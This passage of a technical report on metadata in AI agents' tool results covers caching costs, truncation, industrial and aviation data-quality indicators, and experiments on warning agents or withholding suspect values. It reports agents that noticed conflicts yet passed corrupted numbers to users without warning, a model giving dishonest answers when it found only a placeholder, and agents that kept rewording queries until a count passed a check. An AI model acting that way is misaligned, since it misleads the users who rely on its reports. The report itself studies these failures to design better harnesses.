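  later steps     297,000 × $0.22 / 1,000,000 = $0.065
  total                                       = $0.098
```

Caching cuts the cost by about 93%, to roughly a tenth of a cent per call. That is worth paying in the stock example to avoid a wrong promise to a customer, but it might not be for an agent that makes millions of lookups where an error would do no harm.

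The discount applies only while the earlier text stays the same. If a harness rewrites an `age_seconds` field at every step to keep it current, the provider has to process everything after that field again. If 100,000 tokens follow it, each rewrite raises the cost of that step from about 2 cents to 55 cents. It is much cheaper to leave `as_of` unchanged and add the current time at the end of the context.

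Cached metadata still takes up space in the context, though not much. Park and colleagues examined two collections of real coding sessions, which averaged 99,000 and 140,000 tokens over about 85 steps. In contexts of those lengths, the 6,000 tokens of metadata would be 4 to 6% of the text.

### Whether extra text lowers accuracy

Anthropic warns of "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context grows. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, 2025) tested this on responses from real web services, such as hotel searches and company filings. They merged records to make results of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens and asked models questions about them. From the shortest results to the longest, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large.

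However, 7 of 15 models answered more accurately when Kate and colleagues added a schema that described the result's structure. All 15 improved when they wrote code to extract the answer instead of reading it from the result. The type of extra text therefore matters as well as the amount, since more hotel records make the right one harder to find, while a schema can help a model find it.

Extra records had milder effects in tests by Lin and colleagues, who studied agents that must establish facts before acting. When the researchers added irrelevant records but kept all the necessary evidence available, DeepSeek made 1.65 more lookups per task on average, GLM 0.67 and Qwen 0.33, though the increase for Qwen could be due to chance. DeepSeek and GLM still acted in nearly the same share of tasks, with a change of only about two percentage points.

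Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that old text does limited harm to coding agents. They compared several ways of shortening the history with leaving it alone. On bug fixing, shortening raised success by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token context, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token one. Between those two sizes, the share of runs with unshortened history that failed because they ran out of space fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making room rather than removing distractions.

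None of these experiments added 60 tokens of metadata to an otherwise identical result. Kate and colleagues added up to 70,000 tokens and tested mostly older models, so the losses they found don't show that a few short fields would cause similar ones. In Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests, two such fields made agents more careful. A more realistic danger is a wrapper that copies forty fields from an API, making the one warning that matters hard to find.

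### How fields disappear on the way to the model

A field can also take tokens to produce and never reach the agent. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* examined 720 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux system activity. The harness cut long results at a fixed number of characters. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every one became invalid JSON. Even the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window.

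The cut removed whichever fields came last in the JSON text. In the 742 calls with cut results, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7%. The second list held the evidence for faults in programs that were already running. The agent correctly identified at most 24 of 60 such faults, compared with at least 40 of 60 faults that started a new program.

A controlled experiment showed that the cut isn't necessarily the cause of that gap. The researchers put the fault into a repaired harness and had the agent look for a program that started during the recording:

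| Harness | Correct | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, no broken results | 14 of 15 | 53 |
| Results cut at a fixed length | 15 of 15 | 68 |
| Same cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 |

The researchers had expected the reversed order to lower accuracy because it removed the culprit from the list. But the culprit was also the busiest program, so it appeared at the top of other tables, and the agent found it there after more work. On a larger recording without this second clue, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and 0 of 5 with cut ones. This difference is consistent with what the researchers expected, but there were too few runs to confirm it.

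Metadata should come before the data in a result, because an agent rarely has another way to get metadata that has been cut. The researchers found truncation in two general-purpose frameworks, and both keep the start of the result. The langchain-core framework keeps only the first 500 characters, while smolagents removes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters.

A developer has to check the order in the text the model receives, because some software sorts JSON fields alphabetically. In the earlier `find_orders` result, sorting would move `total_matches` and `sources_answered` behind the long `orders` list. Grouping the metadata under a name such as `about` keeps it in front in either case:

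```
{
  "about": {
    "as_of": "2026-10-07T15:10Z",
    "total_matches": 132,
    "not_answered": ["north"]
  },
  "orders": [ ... ]
}
```

The front of a result is the safer default place for metadata, because a model can't read a field that has been cut off the end. One argument for the end is that Kate and colleagues found models answered more accurately when the relevant record came later in a long result. If a harness cuts results by whole records and always keeps the metadata, it can repeat a critical warning at the end.

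Software that removes text to save money can also remove metadata that agents need. Park and colleagues found that coding and document-search agents later referred to only 27% of the tokens in their tool results, and they built a program that predicts which lines an agent won't need and deletes them. By that measure, a timestamp counts as unused if the agent reads it, finds it recent enough and never mentions it, so such a program needs a rule that protects metadata.

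Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to save context space. To keep the metadata, the harness could replace each cleared result with one line, such as "B-114: 40 units at 06:10, north missing".

### Where each kind of metadata belongs

Not every field has to appear in every result:

| Information | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| Age, missing sources, total matches | At the start of every result |
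| The definition of `as_of` | In the tool's description |
| The details of a failed check | In a result only when the check fails |
| The full provenance record | In a separate record that the agent can request |
| Digests, entity tags, long identifiers | In the harness |

A 60-token definition in the tool's description enters the context once and adds about 6,000 input tokens over 100 steps, compared with 303,000 if every result repeats it.

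Reporting only exceptions saves even more tokens. If 5 of 100 results have a problem, adding 60 tokens to each of those 5 uses 300 tokens of context instead of 6,000. But a result without a warning is then ambiguous, because it may have passed the check or the wrapper may never have run it. SWE-agent's message for commands without output addressed a similar ambiguity. A short field such as `"checks": "pass"` adds few tokens and shows that the result passed. The timestamp should still appear every time, since results age while they stay in the context.

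Providing details on request works only if agents ask for them, and they often don't. In Fan and colleagues' harness, agents could call a tool to recover old results that the harness had removed. In 36 of the 64 test settings with this tool, no agent used it, and having it didn't improve accuracy.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) shows how an unopened file can lead to a wrong answer. In the study, agents ran a chemistry simulator and answered 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the harness saved the simulator's report to a file and showed the agent only a table of contents. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42 to 60% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 10%.

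The GPT models often read a second file instead, which they had set up themselves to give the same results with more digits. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option, and the other file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last digits and chose 2.750. To isolate the effect of delivery, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued each run both with the report in its context and with the table of contents. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

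Telling the agents to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, and GPT-5.2 returned to its usual accuracy. A tool that stores details elsewhere should therefore state which record is authoritative and when to open it. Each request for those details also adds a call, which costs about 2 cents with Opus 5.5 just to reread a context of 100,000 tokens. Five such requests cost more than putting 60 tokens of metadata on each of the 100 results.

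Fields that the harness handles take no space in the context until something goes wrong. Fan and colleagues' harness stores a digest of each file the agent reads. If another program changes the file before the agent edits it, the harness refuses the edit and returns an error, so the model doesn't have to compare digests. This works because any change is a reason to read the file again. But whether a nine-hour-old stock count is too old depends on what the customer wants, so the model needs to see when the stock was counted unless the company has set a limit that the harness can enforce.

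## Data-quality indicators on human operators' displays

Reactor operators and pilots, like agents, act on figures that have passed through several programs. Engineers were marking doubtful readings on these operators' displays long before language models called tools, so industrial standards already define many of the fields a tool designer needs. Even a correctly calculated field can mislead, however, as happened with a cockpit display whose age field made old weather data seem recent.

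### A status code on every value

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines and the software that monitors them. A program that asks for the level of a tank gets more than a number. In OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, the response combines the value with a status code, a source timestamp and a server timestamp. The first two bits of the code give its severity, and OPC Foundation sets a rule for each:

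| Severity | What happened | What the receiving program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The operation succeeded. | Use the value |
| Uncertain | The operation partly succeeded. | Use the value with care |
| Bad | The operation failed. | Never use the value |

A sub-code gives the reason. Servers can't invent their own codes, so a program that knows the standard list can interpret any server's status. One code in OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* fits the stock example almost exactly. `Uncertain_SubNormal` means that a value comes from several sources, of which fewer than the required number were good. The sum from two warehouses could therefore look like this:

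```
value            40
statusCode       Uncertain_SubNormal
sourceTimestamp  2026-10-07T06:10:00Z
serverTimestamp  2026-10-07T06:10:01Z
```

The code doesn't name the missing warehouse, which would need a field of its own.

In OPC UA, the server must replace the value with null when the status is bad, so a program that never checks the status has no number to use by mistake. Some older industrial networks had a code for a bad reading that still carried the last known value. OPC UA converts that code to an uncertain status, because a bad status can't accompany a value.

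Other bits in the status code indicate faults that also occur in tool results, as discussed in earlier sections. One indicates that the meaning of a value has changed, for example because the engineering units are different, and that programs should reread the description before using the value. Another is a kind of truncation flag, set when a queue has overflowed and the server has discarded some changes.

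The standard requires a server that doesn't support status information to return "good", so "good" can mean either that the server found no problem or that it didn't check for one. A wrapper that copies the code needs a way to identify servers without status support, and should report `unknown` for them.

### Two timestamps with different jobs

The source timestamp should show when the value or its status last changed. Each server that passes the value on must keep this timestamp unchanged, so a later program can't make an old reading look new. The server timestamp shows when the server received the value or last determined that it was accurate.

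The OPC Foundation gives the example of a device that checks a value every half second and last reported a change three minutes ago. While the connection works, the lack of a new report means that the value has not changed. The source timestamp is three minutes old, but the server timestamp advances every half second. A program can use both to distinguish a value that has not changed from one that is no longer being checked. A stock count for a part that nobody has touched in three weeks would have an old source timestamp and a recent server timestamp.

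If the connection fails, the server can keep the last good value and mark it `Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable`. The server timestamp then gives the time when the server last checked the connection, and the time when anyone last verified the value is no longer available. A reading from this morning could have a server timestamp from one second ago, so a program that checks the timestamp but not the status would mistake the reading for a current one. A tool designer can prevent this mistake by putting the two times in separate fields, such as `value_confirmed_at` and `connection_checked_at`.

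The last-usable-value codes do not mean that data is stale. Under the standard, the receiving program should detect staleness from the timestamps, much as Nottingham expected web clients to do, so an agent's wrapper should check them.

### Failed and stale readings in a nuclear control room

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review control-room displays against the NUREG-0700 guidelines. The 2020 edition, NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, states that its criteria aren't requirements, so reviewers can accept a design that departs from them. The current edition, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), keeps the section on degraded displays and instruments. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) reprints that section and reviews the research behind it.

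Under the guidelines, a failed sensor should cause a distinct change on the display that directly shows the reading is invalid. For example, a meter's needle might move off the scale. If the needle stopped at a plausible number instead, the failure would be a silent fault.

Each reading should also have a quality indicator, such as valid, invalid, unvalidated or numerical estimate. "Unvalidated" means that software couldn't check the reading, perhaps because no second sensor was available. The reading may still be useful to operators, but they need to know that nobody has confirmed it. OPC UA's default of "good" doesn't distinguish unvalidated readings from valid ones.

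The guidelines describe several ways to validate a reading before an operator sees it:

- A range check finds a failed instrument and keeps its reading out of an average. If three sensors read 50, 52 and 0, averaging all three gives 34, which matches none of them.
- Software can compare several sensors that measure the same quantity.
- It can also compare different quantities that physics connects. Reactor power and the rise in coolant temperature together imply a certain coolant flow, which should agree with the measured flow.

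A display should also let operators distinguish measured values from calculated ones. A flow sensor may measure the flow into a tank, or software may infer it from changes in the tank's level. If the level sensor is faulty, the inferred flow will be wrong too.

Operators should get an alert when communication delays slow the display, since its readings may be stale. A visible date and time can show that a screen is still working. In one chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating the screens. The operators didn't realise, and kept moving valves and waiting for a response until some valves were fully open or closed. The disturbance grew worse, relief valves lifted and the unit shut down. A stopped clock might have revealed the problem, but only if it depended on the same updates as the readings, because a clock running inside the screen would have kept going.

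Not every defect deserves an alarm. The guidelines grade alerts by whether the operator has to act, and send some to maintenance staff instead.

### The age of an image and the age of the weather

NEXRAD is a network of ground-based weather radars in the United States. Service providers combine data from several radars into one image, called a mosaic, and transmit it to aircraft. The cockpit display shows an age beside the image.

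In a safety alert, the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (2012), warned pilots that the age shown on a NEXRAD display is the time since the provider created the radar mosaic, not since the radars observed the weather. The conditions shown "will ALWAYS be older than the age indicated on the display", according to the alert, which AIN's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (2012) quotes. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that the gap can be large because processing takes time and a new mosaic may contain old data from some of the radars. In extreme cases, the oldest data is 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age.

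With invented times, the error works like this:

```
radar A observes the weather    11:58
radar B observes the weather    11:54
radar C observes the weather    11:47
provider creates the mosaic     12:00
pilot looks at the display      12:01

displayed age           = 12:01 - 12:00 =  1 min
age of radar C's data   = 12:01 - 11:47 = 14 min
```

The fault is in how the "age" field is defined: it counts from when the provider's software finishes the mosaic. Nothing in the label indicates this, and a pilot naturally takes it to mean the age of the weather. The display does the subtraction correctly, so a more precise clock wouldn't help. Because a mosaic can't be older than the data in it, the error always makes the weather seem more recent than it is, which is dangerous.

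The NTSB cited two fatal accidents: a helicopter crash near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010, and the breakup of a small aeroplane near Bryan, Texas, in December 2011. ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* reports that the cockpit radar images appeared to be one minute old but lagged real conditions by up to five to eight minutes. In the Texas accident, according to AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, the images available to the pilot should have shown that he was staying clear of rain, but he flew into a developing shower. In eight minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots travels four nautical miles, and a new one can grow in place.

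Such accidents have continued even though pilot guides and official handbooks now cover the delay. A writer for Aviation Week later found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analyses mention NEXRAD. That count can't show whether the alert helped, because it doesn't compare accident rates before and after the alert.

A better display would show the age of the oldest data, or a separate age for each area, because a pilot needs the weather on one route. The inventory service could make the same mistake by adding up three old counts at 15:10 and stamping the total 15:10. Even OPC UA's source timestamp might not prevent this if a developer treated the program that does the addition as the source. Defining `as_of` by the oldest read, as recommended earlier, avoids the error only if each count keeps its own read time until the addition.

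### Experiments on operators and pilots

There is less research on how people handle doubtful readings than the guidelines might suggest. The NRC review found few studies, and most used students and very simple simulators. Many tested whether people could find a fault in unmarked data, so their results show why an indicator might be useful but not whether it works.

The most realistic study took place at Norway's Halden Reactor Project, where two crews handled simulated reactor accidents. Each crew went through five scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The crews noticed the bad instruments in most scenarios. They tended to miss them when concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure. They usually caught them because someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes they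 opened a valve and saw that a reading didn't change as it should. Instrument failures still confused and delayed the crews and led them to use incorrect procedures. With only two crews, the researchers could analyse the results only qualitatively.

Reising and Sanderson measured how well people could tell a broken sensor from a real fault in the process. Forty-four students, in four groups of 11, ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Two groups had a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, while the other two had a graphical display that showed how quantities were related. Within each pair, one group's display used a full set of sensors and the other's used a minimal set, with software calculating the missing values.

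Only the group with the graphical display and all the sensors diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. The group with the same display and the minimal set of sensors did worst. To see why, suppose a tank's level sensor drifts upwards. If software calculates the inflow from the level, the calculated inflow rises too, and the display consistently but wrongly shows the tank filling up. With a separate inflow sensor, the operator sees a rising level but equal flows in and out, which can't both be right. Likewise, when a tool computes two fields from the same count, their agreement isn't evidence that the count is correct.

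One faulty sensor can also distort an entire graphical display. Moray and colleagues tested a display that joined the values of 35 sensors into a single curve. It generally improved detection and diagnosis, but the curve became very hard to interpret when one sensor failed. Separate gauges would have left the other 34 readings usable.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested a reliability indicator. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected icing and advised them how to respond. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw the aid's confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by icing and was more likely to reverse its first response when that response wasn't working. The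 result favours indicators that vary from case to case, since an overall figure can't show which piece of advice to doubt.

An indicator loses its value if it's often wrong. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true, depending on the group. About 90% of the participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. Someone in the 25% group who did this without being able to tell true alarms from false ones would miss about three-quarters of the true ones.

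### Which lessons apply to agents

The radar lesson is the safest to apply to agents because it doesn't depend on human perception. If a field gives the time of the wrong event, neither a pilot nor a language model can work out the right time from it. The field's definition has to name the event from which age is measured.

Marking the value itself is also likely to help. A separate status field can get lost in a summary, or an agent can read it and ignore it. Replacing an unusable value with null, as OPC UA does, at least removes the number. But the null needs a plain reason next to it, since Sethi and colleagues' model often gave dishonest answers when it found only a placeholder. For a value that is incomplete but still useful, a designer can put the limitation in the field's name:

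```
{
  "units_all_warehouses": null,
  "units_east_and_south": 40,
  "reason": "The northern warehouse timed out."
}
```

This result contains no total that an agent could misquote. It would take an experiment to find out whether agents handle it better than `"units": 40` with a `partial` flag.

The advice to keep warnings rare applies to agents too, though partly for a different reason. People learn over a shift or a career that an alarm is usually false. A model's weights don't change between calls, so it can't learn from false warnings in yesterday's task to ignore today's unless the harness keeps them in its memory or context. But uninformative warnings still cause problems, such as the needless questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. OPC UA and the nuclear guidelines suggest a workable design, with a short status on every value and a warning only when someone has to act.

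Other practices depend on human senses and attention. An off-scale needle, a flashing light or a stopped clock works because a person notices a change on a familiar display. A model that reads tool results as text has no such display, and a warning in capital letters may or may not have a comparable effect. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study saw the displayed confidence change as they flew, while an agent usually gets one score with each result.

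Designers also need to test separately how false warnings affect an agent within a single long task. They could fill the early part of the agent's context with warnings that later prove true 25, 50 or 75% of the time, then present a true one before an irreversible action. If the agent becomes less likely to stop as the earlier warnings become less reliable, it has the same weakness as the people in Bliss and colleagues' experiment. If it stops equally often in every condition, the main harm from false warnings is that they interrupt work.

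## Warning the agent, letting it abstain, or withholding the result

When a harness detects evidence that a tool result is wrong, it can attach a warning, tell the agent it may abstain, or remove the suspect value. In the stock example, the harness could return the total of 40 with a note that the northern warehouse timed out, or return the note without the total. The better choice depends on how agents respond to warnings, and a badly designed test can easily produce misleading results.

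### How to test a field

A test of the `status` field in the stock result needs four versions of the same task. The count covers either two warehouses or all three, and the result either includes the field or omits it, while the prompt and the tools stay the same. Without the clean runs, where the count covers all three warehouses, an agent that refused every order would get a perfect score.

Each run needs three scores:

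| Score | When a warehouse is missing | When all three answered |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | The agent mentions the gap. | It reports no gap. |
| Acts | It asks for the northern count. | It makes no needless call. |
| Ends correct | It promises only what the evidence supports, or abstains. | It fills the order. |

These scores can move in different directions. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered the task about equally often, so recovery scores alone would have shown little difference between them.

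Kraishan counted a task as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a clean run by the same model. But two clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout or a corrupted value, about 60% of runs matched, so these faults had little measurable effect on the final state. Without repeated clean runs for comparison, the faults would have appeared to cause failures in about 40% of tasks. The measure also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong stock count and repeats it to a customer, the task can still count as recovered because no record has changed.

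An agent can also notice a fault in a tool's result and still pass that result on to the user. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results of a web search, a code executor and an assistant that summarises documents. With the code executor, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of the runs in which they went on to give the corrupted number. In most of these runs, they also wrote down the correct number. Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained corrupted content included a warning to the user.

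The wording of the prompt can distort a test of reliability labels. Yang and colleagues attached such labels to corrupted search results and told six models to consider them. The models gave the corrupted answer in 75.4% of runs with neither label nor instruction, 74.9% with the label "High" and 70.3% with "Low". Only the 4.6-point difference between "High" and "Low" isolates the effect of the label, because both conditions included the instruction. For gpt-oss-20b, corrupted answers fell from 81.4% with neither label nor instruction to 74.6% even with the label "High", so the instruction may have made this model more careful regardless of the label.

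Instructions can also lower accuracy when tool results are correct, which can be detected only by testing on clean runs. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, corrupted answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further calls lowered corrupted answers to 70.0% without reducing accuracy. In Kraishan's trials, a vaguer instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected had no measurable effect.

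The test should also deliver the result through a real tool call. Models adopted a corrupted calculation in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code executor, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output.

Even when warned, an agent may give a number it distrusts if the prompt seems to require one, so the test has to specify whether the agent may abstain. What a warning can achieve also depends on whether another tool could supply the right answer. If none can, the best possible outcome is abstention, which a test of completed tasks would count as failure.

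### Checking a count with extra queries

Dip and colleagues found three kinds of silent fault across 11 of 15 public research APIs. Ten APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, reported 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs that the team could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, with no error.

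Their program, SilentGuard, detects an ignored filter with an identity that holds for any two conditions A and B:

```
N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)
```

Suppose A means "open orders for B-114" and B means "overdue". The company has 132 such orders, of which 30 are overdue:

| Query | Correct server | Server that ignores "overdue" |
|---|---|---|
| N(A and B) | 30 | 132 |
| N(A and not B) | 102 | 132 |
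| Sum of the two | 132 | 264 |
| N(A) | 132 | 132 |

An agent that asks the second server for overdue orders gets 132, which is plausible. The harness then sends the other two queries itself and finds that 264 doesn't equal 132. It repeats the test for each condition in the request, so three conditions can require six extra queries.

The identity can't detect a fault that affects every count consistently. If the northern order book were missing from all three queries, the counts might be 20, 70 and 90, which still add up, so the tool needs a coverage field too. The check can also fail on a correct server, for example if some orders have no due date and match neither "overdue" nor "not overdue", or if new orders arrive between queries.

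SilentGuard handles each result in these steps:

1. If the result passes every check, the agent receives it unchanged.
2. If it fails, the harness repeats the call once and passes on the new result if that one passes.
3. If it fails again on an exact check, such as the count identity, the harness removes the value and tells the agent that it may try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined. It then accepts only a count that has passed. After rejecting two other answers, it answers "cannot be determined" itself.
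4. If only a learned check failed, the value stays visible with a warning.

A learned check compares a result with a pattern found in earlier results, such as "prices are positive", which may have exceptions. SilentGuard estimates the check's false-alarm rate as `1 / (n + 2)`, where `n` is the number of clean examples in which the pattern held. It withholds the value only if the estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. The best-supported pattern in the team's tests had 52, so learned checks produced only warnings in those tests.

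### What a warning changed

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The API returned only counts, so agents couldn't inspect the records, and each fault repeated on every call. The table shows percentages of runs. The first three columns are for runs with a fault:

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct on clean runs |
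|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warned it and named tools for recovery | 37.2 | 9.8 | 52.9 | 82.5 |
| Warned it and allowed it to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

Agents showed signs of noticing the warning. In a version with an earlier form of the check, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning.

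The drop from 70.1% to 1.7% overstates the effect of withholding, because SilentGuard's message also allows the agent to abstain. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with the 18.2% for a warning with permission to abstain. Withholding still does better, mostly because it works more consistently across models. With a warning and permission, wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, but no model exceeded 4% when the harness withheld the value.

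Permission needed evidence to work. The same prompt without a warning left 73.3% of answers wrong. A second language model that judged each result showed that enforcement needs evidence too:

| Judge's information | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks what the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The request and response only | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| Also the extra count queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

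Removing the failed count also mattered. When the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept changing its query until another count passed.

### Stronger models and clean runs

Dip and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of wrong answers with a fault and the second is the percentage of correct answers on clean runs:

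| What the harness did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4 / 98.6 | 62.3 / 93.1 | 59.0 / 84.7 |
| Warned the agent | 11.3 / 77.8 | 53.9 / 68.1 | 63.2 / 69.4 |
| Warned it and allowed it to abstain | 2.3 / 86.1 | 35.9 / 76.4 | 45.1 / 73.6 |
| Withheld the value | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 98.6 | 1.4 / 95.8 |

A warning alone changed Sol's behaviour, but not Terra's or Luna's. All three models lost accuracy on clean runs in both warning conditions. False alarms probably didn't cause this, because the check raised none on clean results when the researchers ran the harness without a model. The models ran on an internal platform at Genentech, the biotechnology company where some of the researchers work, and its rules prevent them from releasing the logs, so outsiders can't look for the cause.

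The researchers also tried telling the three models to run the count check themselves, which was a worse remedy. Only 4.5% of answers were wrong on runs with a fault, but the share of correct answers on clean runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

### Withholding prevents errors but rarely recovers answers

In runs with a fault, SilentGuard lowered the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost answers had been correct because the fault affected only the check. For example, one fault made the server ignore "not", which broke the harness's extra queries but often left the requested count correct. Unguarded agents were wrong in only 6.2% of the runs with this fault.

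Agents recovered answers in a test on nine real APIs, where the documentation gave one filter a slightly wrong name. SilentGuard raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5% and cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a simpler check, which compared each request with the API's published parameters and returned an error if a name was unknown, so the agent could correct its request. This check alone gave 70.8% correct answers.

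After finishing SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran 216 tests on the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much weaker result than on the original faults, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining errors came from results that had passed the check. In one new fault, part of the database timed out, as the northern warehouse did. The check failed in all 36 of those tests, so SilentGuard withheld 20 wrong counts and 16 right ones.

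The researchers also had the harness try to repair a suspect count by calculating it another way. On the new faults, this gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, 49 of which the harness had marked as verified.

### Telling the agent which tools could help

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) left the decision to the agent. Their program learns patterns, which they call outcome contracts, from clean runs on other tasks. For example, it may learn that a price is always positive, that an order's status is one of a few words, or that the flight number in the result matches the one in the request. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern held in every example and there were enough examples, such as three for the rule that a number is positive.

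When a result breaks a pattern, the agent still receives the result, along with a notice. For a stock lookup that returned the wrong part, it might look like this:

```
{
  "tool_result": {"part": "B-141", "units": 40},
  "outcome_contract": {
    "status": "inconsistent",
    "violation": {
      "property": "learned_echo_mismatch",
      "path": "part",
      "expected": "B-114",
      "observed": "B-141"
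    },
    "admissible_recovery_tools": ["get_stock", "query_warehouse"]
  }
}
```

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 workflows from ToolMaze, a benchmark in which several tools can often do the same step. With the notices, agents completed 90 of 320 workflow runs (28.1%), up from 35 (10.9%) without them. Of the 320 pairings of a model with a workflow, 62 succeeded only with notices and 7 only without them. After a notice, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time and repeated the same call 14.0% of the time.

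Further experiments with two DeepSeek models tested which part of the notice helped. In one, the harness attached a general caution to every tool result, with or without the list of tools:

| Notice | Workflows completed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 114 |
| Caution without a list of tools | 30 of 114 |
| Caution with a list of tools | 43 of 114 |

In another experiment, agents received the list with either a general caution or a description of the exact violation. They completed 43 of 114 workflows with the caution and 40 with the description. The diagnostic detail had no detectable benefit, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

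None of the 270 tool descriptions named a tool's substitutes, so the list gave agents new information about the task, which may partly explain why it helped, regardless of any faults. Since the caution appeared on every result, the experiment can't show how much agents were responding to suspect results and how much they were just planning better in general.

The learned patterns also missed many faults. The program detected about 46% of the faults modelled on Wu's incidents with a personal assistant, and it caught none of the eight truncated results given to each of two models. A truncated result breaks no learned pattern, so detecting it would take something like a count of the records. Notices didn't raise the completion rate in this test, where about two-thirds of the workflows succeeded without them.

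### Why both results can be right

| | SilentGuard's count tasks | Outcome Monitors on ToolMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A well-formed but wrong count, repeated on every call | A value that often breaks a pattern, on the first call or on every call |
| Evidence | Extra queries that contradict the count | Patterns that may have exceptions |
| Alternative | Usually none | Often another tool, or a second try |
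| Measure | Wrong answers | Completed workflows |

If no tool can supply the right count, advising an agent to look elsewhere can at best lead it to abstain. In Dip and colleagues' test, naming recovery tools reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, but it also reduced correct answers. On ToolMaze, the same kind of advice led agents to tools that worked. An agent that always abstained would give no wrong answers but would also complete no workflows.

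Each team's method also helps only when its checks can detect the fault. When Dip and colleagues ran Outcome Monitors on their count tasks, 72.2% of answers were wrong, mainly because the learned patterns flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs. On ToolMaze, SilentGuard had only learned checks, so it never withheld a value. It completed 36.0% of workflows with silent faults, compared with 30.5% for Outcome Monitors, but 52.5% of clean runs, compared with 57.1%.

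Sending every call twice worked better than either when the fault affected only the first call, completing 60.4% of workflows. It barely helped with lasting faults, and it repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run.

### When the model should decide

An agent can take the user's request into account, while a general check in the harness usually can't. A current count of 40 units from two warehouses is enough to fill an order for 30, so a harness that withheld the whole result would block the order needlessly.

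False alarms are another reason to let the model decide. In one audit, Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of clean ones. If 1% of a company's tool results were faulty, the flags on 10,000 results would be:

```
faulty results flagged:    100 × 0.796  =  80
clean results flagged:   9,900 × 0.0139 = 138
share of false alarms:   138 / (80 + 138) = 63%
```

A harness that withheld every flagged result would mostly remove correct data, which the agent could still use if it were only warned. But false warnings did some harm. Among 114 pairs of clean runs, five workflows failed only with the warnings and five succeeded only with them.

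The overall effect on clean runs was zero, but the data are compatible with a loss of 5.26 points, and the gain on faulty runs could be as low as 11.25 points. In that worst case, the notices would help on balance only if faults affected enough tasks:

```
11.25 × p > 5.26 × (1 - p)
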